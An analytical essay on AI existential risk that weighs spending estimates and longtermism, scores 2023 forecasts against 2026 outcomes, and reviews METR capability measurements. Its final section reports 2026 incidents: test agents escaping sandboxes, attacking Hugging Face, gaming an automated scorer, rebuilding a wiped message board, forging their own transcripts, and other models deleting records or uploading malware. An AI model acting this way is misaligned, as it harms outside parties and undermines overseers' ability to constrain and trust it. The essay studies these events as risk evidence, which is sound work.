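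The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even if he placed no value on future generations. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

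Jones's answer depends on how much risk the money removes. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admired Jones's willingness to tackle the question without good data. But in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) also pointed to the "huge uncertainty" about the model's inputs.

### MacAskill's reply

In his comment under *Long termism vs existential risk*, MacAskill partly agreed with Alexander. He wrote that a sane world would be doing far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he was nervous about any campaign that did not promote "what we fundamentally believe or care about", and he was more confident in the weaker form of longtermism than in claims about AI. He accepted that other people might be more confident in the claims about AI.

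He worried that people who learn a method without the goal behind it will keep using the method when it no longer serves the goal, or drop it for the wrong reasons. For example, if animal campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken. That is bad for animals, since producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cows.

MacAskill applied this to AI by imagining that progress slowed considerably over the next ten years and near-term extinction came to seem unlikely. People who had joined because they feared for their own lives would move on to something else, whereas a longtermist would look for the next-best way to protect the future. Those who had spread the warning would also have a bad reputation. The risk of being discredited within ten years is a disadvantage for anyone building a movement, but it is closer to an advantage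 for outsiders, who can test such a warning more easily than one about the year 30,000.

He also feared that some converts would draw the opposite conclusion. People who care mainly about themselves and their contemporaries, once told how much AI could change the world, might decide that the benefits, possibly including "a digital immortality of bliss", were worth a modest risk of extinction, and push for faster development. According to *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post about earlier work by Jones, the risk a society should tolerate for these benefits depends mainly on how much growth AI would bring, how dangerous it is, and how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

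A reader of Alexander's post gave an extreme example. Suppose we could switch on a wonderful AI today with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, or wait a hundred years for one that was a thousand times safer. Someone who counts only people alive today would switch it on now, because those people will be dead in a hundred years, while a longtermist would wait. So people who worry about AI without being longtermists can still disagree with longtermists about how long to delay it.

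Another reader objected that MacAskill's approach was strictly harder, because anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to believe the claims about AI at some point, and starting with longtermism only adds a controversial step. The same reader doubted that many people accept those claims but decide against working on the problem because they do not care about future generations. That seems right as a description of recruitment, but MacAskill was asking what the recruits would do later if the facts changed.

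### Whether extinction should come first

Alexander had shown that people who care only about the living have a reason to prevent extinction. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubted that this reason is enough to put extinction ahead of everything else. After testing the claim in Alexander's post and similar ones, he argued that ranking extinction above near-term causes, or above catastrophes that people would survive, may require some concern for future people.

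Shulman and Thornley do not contradict him, because they were answering an easier question. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for about $4,300 needs a much lower cost per life than a government willing to spend $7 million to save one. The table shows what $1 billion would achieve under four sets of invented assumptions. The last column counts only American lives, as Shulman and Thornley do.

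| Chance of extinction | Share of that risk that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved worldwide | Cost per life | Cost per American life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 | $3 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | $1.25 million | $30 million |

Only the top row beats the charities, but the top three would all meet the American government's standard if we leave out discounting. Someone could therefore think that governments spend far too little on AI risk and still give all their own money to malaria nets, without being inconsistent or appealing to future generations.

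Even the top row's cost of $1,250 a life may hold only for early donations. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that the first billion dollars would do a great deal of good, but that later donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less as the best opportunities ran out. That would raise the cost to between $12,500 and $125,000 a life, which is more than the charities need to save one.

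A separate problem is that extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction if only the living count. A pandemic that killed 99% of eight billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and one that killed everybody would kill 80 million more, which is about 1% worse. On that view, there is little reason to build refuges where a few survivors could start again. Shulman and Thornley give refuges as their main example of something that benefits future generations but hardly anyone alive now. They think governments should fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

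Many people already have some of that concern. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

The reader who expected diminishing returns thought that making extinction the top priority probably means valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. That is more than the near-term framing requires but much less than strong longtermism does. It amounts to caring about the equivalent of 80 to 800 billion people, while Bostrom's calculation used 10⁵².

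## How the forecasts and the sceptics' predictions have fared since 2023

By late November 2026, three years and eight months after the pause letter, many of the claims both sides had made in 2023 could be checked. The evidence bears on three separate questions: whether AI improved quickly, whether AGI has arrived, and whether either would make extinction likely. People often assume that a yes to the first means a yes to the other two.

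The table lists each main claim as held, failed or open. A claim held if it was true at the time it referred to, and failed if it was false then. It is open if that time has not come, or if nobody independent has checked it.

| Who and when | Claim | What had happened by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Even odds of transformative AI by 2052, later revised to about 2040 | Economic growth had not jumped | Open |
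| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI in "20 years or less", perhaps five | The five years end in March 2028 | Open |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Two years later, AI still could not reliably do a remote assistant's job | Failed |
| Metaculus, cited by Tegmark, April 2023 | Superintelligence within a year of AGI | AGI had not arrived | Open |
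| Kapoor and Narayanan, March 2023 | Model size was no longer the main driver of progress | Much of the progress came from new training methods and better surrounding software | Held |
| The same | Exam scores say little about real use | AI did far better on tests than on its developers' own work | Held |
| The same | Disinformation is limited by distribution, not production | Their own study of election deepfakes agreed with them | Open |
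| The same | Attackers could hijack assistants connected to other software | Security researchers did so repeatedly | Held |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Progress sped up | Failed |
| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | Rapid progress in mathematics was "pure fantasy" | OpenAI claimed proofs of hundreds of open problems | Failed, if the proofs hold |

### The defenders' claims

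Most of the defenders' claims are still unresolved because their forecasts cover long periods. Cotra's 2022 distribution left an 85% chance that transformative AI would come after 2030, so its absence in 2026 hardly counts against her forecast, and its arrival in 2028 would not count heavily against it either. Such a wide distribution accurately reflects her uncertainty, but it would take decades to show that it was wrong.

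Her revisions are a little more informative. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's review of her model noticed that she and Carlsmith had both changed their estimates in the direction that opinion around them had moved. The commenter suspected social pressure but didn't accuse either of dishonesty. New evidence could also have changed everyone's minds, so we can't tell from the pattern which happened.

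The pause letter's claim about "general tasks" was in the present tense, which makes it easier to check. Two years later, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The post said that AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of steps with software tools, could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. If that was true in 2025, GPT-4 was not competitive with people at general tasks in 2023. A defender could reply that the letter said "becoming" and was right about the direction, but that reading makes the claim a forecast with no date, which cannot be checked.

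### The sceptics' claims

An article by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and expected AI to advance quickly, supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about model size in *AI Snake Oil*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four drivers of progress. Size matters mostly to the first, pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The others are reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent.

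The claim held, but it was no reason to expect a slowdown. Applications built on existing models mattered, as Kapoor and Narayanan had expected, but the laboratories also kept making the models much better.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about disinformation is harder to settle. They thought that falsehoods were easy to write but hard to get people to see. According to the list of essays in their *At a glance*, in 2024 they examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation was "not an AI problem". This is evidence for their view, but they were checking their own prediction and looked at only one year's elections.

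The sceptics were right about the security of connected assistants. Researchers have hijacked many of these assistants by hiding instructions in emails or web pages, a technique called prompt injection. In the best-known incidents of 2026, however, AI agents did the hacking themselves, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) mentions.

Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was "hitting a wall". He doubted that larger networks would ever reason reliably without other methods. His claim failed as a forecast that progress would stall, but his narrower complaint, that networks capable of impressive things still make elementary mistakes, has held up better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind makes the same complaint and lists reasoning among the unsolved problems. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI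 chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that systems able to solve hard mathematical problems still make basic logical errors.

### What METR's task lengths measure

The most widely quoted evidence of fast progress is a METR chart based on the 50% time horizon, a measure explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour or that it can do everything a person could do in an hour.

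METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks than the original set. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year:

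40 hours × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 400 hours

That is about ten working weeks. If the doubling time slowed to seven months, the result would be about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* pointed out that a system that succeeds half the time is transformative for a developer who checks each result and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. They thought unsupervised commercial use needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

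A simple model shows how much difference that makes. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t, if its 50% horizon is H, is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the system would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Real failures don't follow the formula exactly, but a system with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

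METR's own staff have warned against reading too much into the chart. Derek Thompson reports that one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were doing so in "a bunch of ways". Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that an intriguing graph does not necessarily mean much. Forecasters have relied on METR's chart anyway. The AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

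### The Epoch index and ARC-AGI-3

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, faster than before. Points are hard to interpret on their own, but Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. By that rule, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months. The index and METR's chart therefore roughly agree, though both depend on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

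ARC-AGI-3 instead puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve, and the system has to work out the rules for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores come from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which it treats as the fair way to compare companies' models. It got the higher one by allowing features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it had already seen. Either score is a very large advance in six months. The 37-point difference also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 point that the software around a model is important. The foundation did not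 claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

### The same systems on real work

Agents perform less well in the developers' own records than in the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

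Naam, a technology writer, argues that such figures show the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's number for vague instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a generally skilled programmer. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at 40 hours could therefore take an OpenAI researcher four hours, and OpenAI's agents succeed at tasks of about that length between 35% and 46% of the time. So the two sources may be close at the 50% success level. A tenfold difference in speed cannot explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps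 at the 80% level, which is why the charts seem most misleading for people who need reliable work.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This argument is weaker, since OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers now give agents harder tasks, the success rate understates the improvement.

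In its November update, METR tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics but not when the answer is a new research direction.

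Newer models have not obviously fixed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes extinction risk seriously, reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in late November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He wrote that it had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

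In 2023 the argument about recursive self-improvement was theoretical. In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside assessment of whether it had begun, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and they attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

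Cotra, who now works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks it the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Progress depends on both computation and better algorithms. If computation grew no faster than before, algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and she takes a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

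2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her guess to about ten. She now writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the speed-up compounds, implies superintelligence within a year, but she does not present this as a new median.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Naam thinks much of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending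 and other inputs could explain much of it. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. That is only about 17% above Epoch's figure for the whole field.

The critics' complaint about having to trust companies also applies here. METR is independent, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

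### How well people forecast the progress

Todd compared recent forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
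| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
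| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. The Institute concluded in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

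AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' latest survey, which polled more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of a result like the Millennium proof by the end of 2027 at 7%. Experts have not finished checking that proof, and doing so could take years.

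This record is bad for anyone who said in 2023 that talk of rapid progress was mostly hype. However, Todd was one of the forecasters he was grading, and most of the questions concerned test scores, where AI has improved fastest. The one question about the wider economy turned out as nearly everyone, including the sceptics, expected.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has also done better than many readers expected. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reviewed the group's forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026, and Todd summarises their grading as progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, sixteen months of actual progress matched roughly the first eleven to fourteen months of the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading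 company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Whether AGI has arrived, and when people expect it

AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, had not arrived by November 2026, and even the forecasters who expect it soonest still put it in the future. Agents that fail at more than half of a laboratory's two-to-four-hour research tasks do not meet that definition, however good they are at mathematics. Hassabis lists memory, learning from new experience and consistent reasoning among the missing abilities.

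Their dates are spread over more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | When asked | What they forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
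| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system, by a stricter test | October 2032 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would rather have than the best human research team | 2027 |

The definition of AGI in the first row comes from *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, in which Lee (2026) compares several of these forecasts and asks how anyone could grade them. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, to which they gave a median probability of 80%. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047, although they had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had.

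Lee's strongest complaint is about the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich grades his own predictions each year and scored last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. "AGI 2027" will be much harder to grade because he did not say what would count.

Both Metaculus dates were later than they had been in early 2025, even though test scores had been higher than forecast. A forecaster can be impressed by the scores and still conclude that the abilities AI lacks will take longer to develop. The July figures also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to change its mind.

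Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's result to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance. They estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think an AI researcher better than the best human team is likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

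The group deserves credit for admitting such a large surprise. But a model that was this wrong in three months is a poor guide to the next thirteen, and the group revised its forecast mostly because of one company's heavily redacted data. The group also says that it wrote quickly and that the modelling may contain errors. One advantage of this forecast over Cotra's is that everyone will know by January 2028 whether it was right.

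Hassabis has also shortened his forecast quickly. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three. He uses a demanding definition, including a test in which an AI system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to discover general relativity by itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). But he has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which makes his dates weaker evidence of what he expects.

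### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is now the most developed statement of the sceptics' position. They later gave their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the same name. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, whose largest effects will take decades, rather than something like a separate species. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They intend their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI.

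The prediction depends on how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method from the making of products, their early use, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. People then have to find uses for the product and rearrange their work around it. A sudden advance in the models doesn't speed up these later stages by the same amount, and a test of a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful.

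The two have kept to this view as the models have improved. In May 2025 they argued that AGI "is not a milestone", because no level of capability would bring sudden effects. In June 2026 they gave reasons why AI had not replaced software engineers and would not, and in August they reported from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's judgement tests later gave similar results. Kapoor welcomed the tests and told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him.

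Narayanan and Kapoor have also turned down evidence that seemed to help them. Interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this strange and asked how solid anyone's views could be if one product update changed them. Their position is consistent, but it also makes their thesis hard to test, because by the same reasoning an impressive model would not refute it.

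The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is how fast AI spreads and what it does to the economy. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which fits their view, but Todd and most other forecasters also expected none by 2026, so this doesn't yet favour either side. Revenue and use at work have both grown faster than forecasters predicted, which counts slightly against slow adoption. AI research is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a laboratory that builds its own tools does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. Progress there could speed up while the rest of the economy adapts slowly. If the doubling METR reports is real and continues, their account of how technologies spread gives no reason to expect it to stop.

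Critics who don't believe in superintelligence still disagree about how to treat the AI that already exists. Some reject the word "normal" altogether, as the education writer Audrey Watters did in a November 2026 talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### What fast progress says about extinction

This evidence bears most directly on one factor in the three-factor formula, the chance of AGI by a given year. That chance should be higher for most dates than a reasonable person thought in 2023. The AI Futures Project's fear of what comes next rests on another claim, that companies are not on track to make such a system share their aims. Time horizons and index scores cannot establish that claim.

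A good record of forecasting AI capability also doesn't show that a forecaster is right about extinction. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than experts have, and in the 2022 tournament they also gave the lower estimate of extinction risk, 0.38% against 3%. If a superforecaster's 0.38% assumed only a 50% chance of AGI by 2100, raising that chance to 100% would double the estimate to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement would then have to come from what the two groups think would happen after AGI.

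Fast progress weakens two of the critics' arguments. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's assumption that runaway AI was some way off is harder to defend now that serious forecasters expect automated AI research next year. If even a modest share of OpenAI's proofs survive checking, anyone who agrees with Bender and Hanna that language models cannot reason will have to explain how one produced those proofs.

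## Whether tests and incidents have made loss of control less hypothetical

A higher chance of AGI makes extinction more likely only if people might lose control of it. Loss of control is the second factor in the three-factor formula, and in 2023 many critics treated it as speculation at best. Since then, AI agents have broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers, so the argument no longer has to rely on thought experiments.

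### What the critics said would have to change

Richards and colleagues named two "red flags" that would show when a hypothetical risk was becoming a pressing one: either a fully automated supply chain for AI or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

They also assumed that people would see the warning signs. They compared fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. In both cases, they argued, an unlimited loss outweighs every other consideration, however small its probability. But they said that hell comes without warning, whereas "we will know in advance" when extinction by AI is becoming more credible, and people can step in.

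None of the incidents of 2026 involved an automated supply chain or weapons of mass destruction, so they meet neither condition. They do test the assumption that people will notice a warning and act on it. They also bear on something the essay says little about, which is whether an AI system would act against its operators in the first place. It helps to separate the steps between ordinary misbehaviour and extinction:

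| Step | What would count | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside instructions | The system does what its instructions ruled out | Yes, many times |
| Leaving the permitted environment | It reaches computers or networks that its operators had closed to it | Yes |
| Resisting correction | It works against people who are trying to stop or change it | Weak and disputed evidence |
| Causing large-scale harm | Many people die, or a society needs years to recover | No |
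| Threatening extinction | Nobody could intervene, survive or rebuild | No |

An accident could explain either of the first two steps but is less likely to explain the third, so much depends on whether the third has happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve hidden text. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

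Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Stuck agents began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and reached the internet through the same service.

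Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed during six days at OpenAI. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.) About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

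Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Agents had already worked out a general way to produce the hidden text. But they had also read the research paper behind the test, and in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got the text. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

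The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert that day, and the next day it linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) objects to words like "cheating" and "hacking", arguing that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they were following a logical path to an outside server. OpenAI did leave the path open, but the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it.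 We should continue."

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. One model read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed. Another reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth uploaded malicious software that real systems then installed.

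Anthropic had connected these models to the internet by mistake, so they did not have to break through any barrier to reach it. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that AI will break through one, though they are good evidence that a badly run test can hurt outsiders.

METR has documented dozens of smaller cases across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. In December 2025, researchers working with an Alibaba model called ROME noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March.

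That increase of about 8% is hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, within the 30 days, and the publicity may have led people to report more. The count would also rise if companies ran more agents, even if each agent behaved no worse.

### Whether the agents resisted correction

OpenAI had wiped the agents' message board once before the attack. On 5 July its security team responded to an outage by blocking a route that agents had exploited, and it later rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July agents in a new round of tests had set up another board.

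The security team had not understood what the board was for and cleared it only as a side effect, so rebuilding it was less defiant than it looks. The agents that rebuilt it were new runs that met the same obstacles and found a similar way around them. Still, the tendency remained in the model, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to correct such behaviour by cleaning up after it.

When people did intervene, some agents offered little resistance. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One posted on the message board that its stolen credentials had stopped working. Another attributed the failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

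The evidence about concealment is more worrying, because people can't correct behavior they can't see. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts recording what agents reasoned and did. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% succeeded in places, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test of the technique.

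The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving people. However, the techniques altered the same records that a human investigator would read. The searches found no agent that alerted a person to the attack, and only three to six that considered doing so.

A weakness of these findings is that they rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The three investigators used the model because the transcripts were far too long for them to read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had also agreed the scope with OpenAI in advance, and it did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

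In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, says that "significant loss of control" is already happening. He has a good case under the panel's definition, since OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, largely because it was not watching them. The incident does not meet a stricter definition, which requires that operators cannot stop or correct the system, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert.

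### How far artificial tests can be trusted

A common objection to laboratory evidence of AI deception is that researchers build an opportunity to deceive into the scenario and then report that the model used it. OpenAI's test was artificial. The company told agents to break into software, gave many of them tasks that no model had solved, let some of them reason at extreme length, and left out safeguards that are in the versions customers use.

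A follow-up experiment by OpenAI shows how much those conditions mattered. It measured how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while attempting the same tasks. Adding the standing instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's models in ChatGPT could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. This is some of the best evidence against alarm, though it comes from the company that makes the model.

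A 100-fold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs without safeguards and 0.1% with them. A company that runs 20,000 agents would still have 20 misbehaving, and in July a single agent started the main message board that hundreds of others joined.

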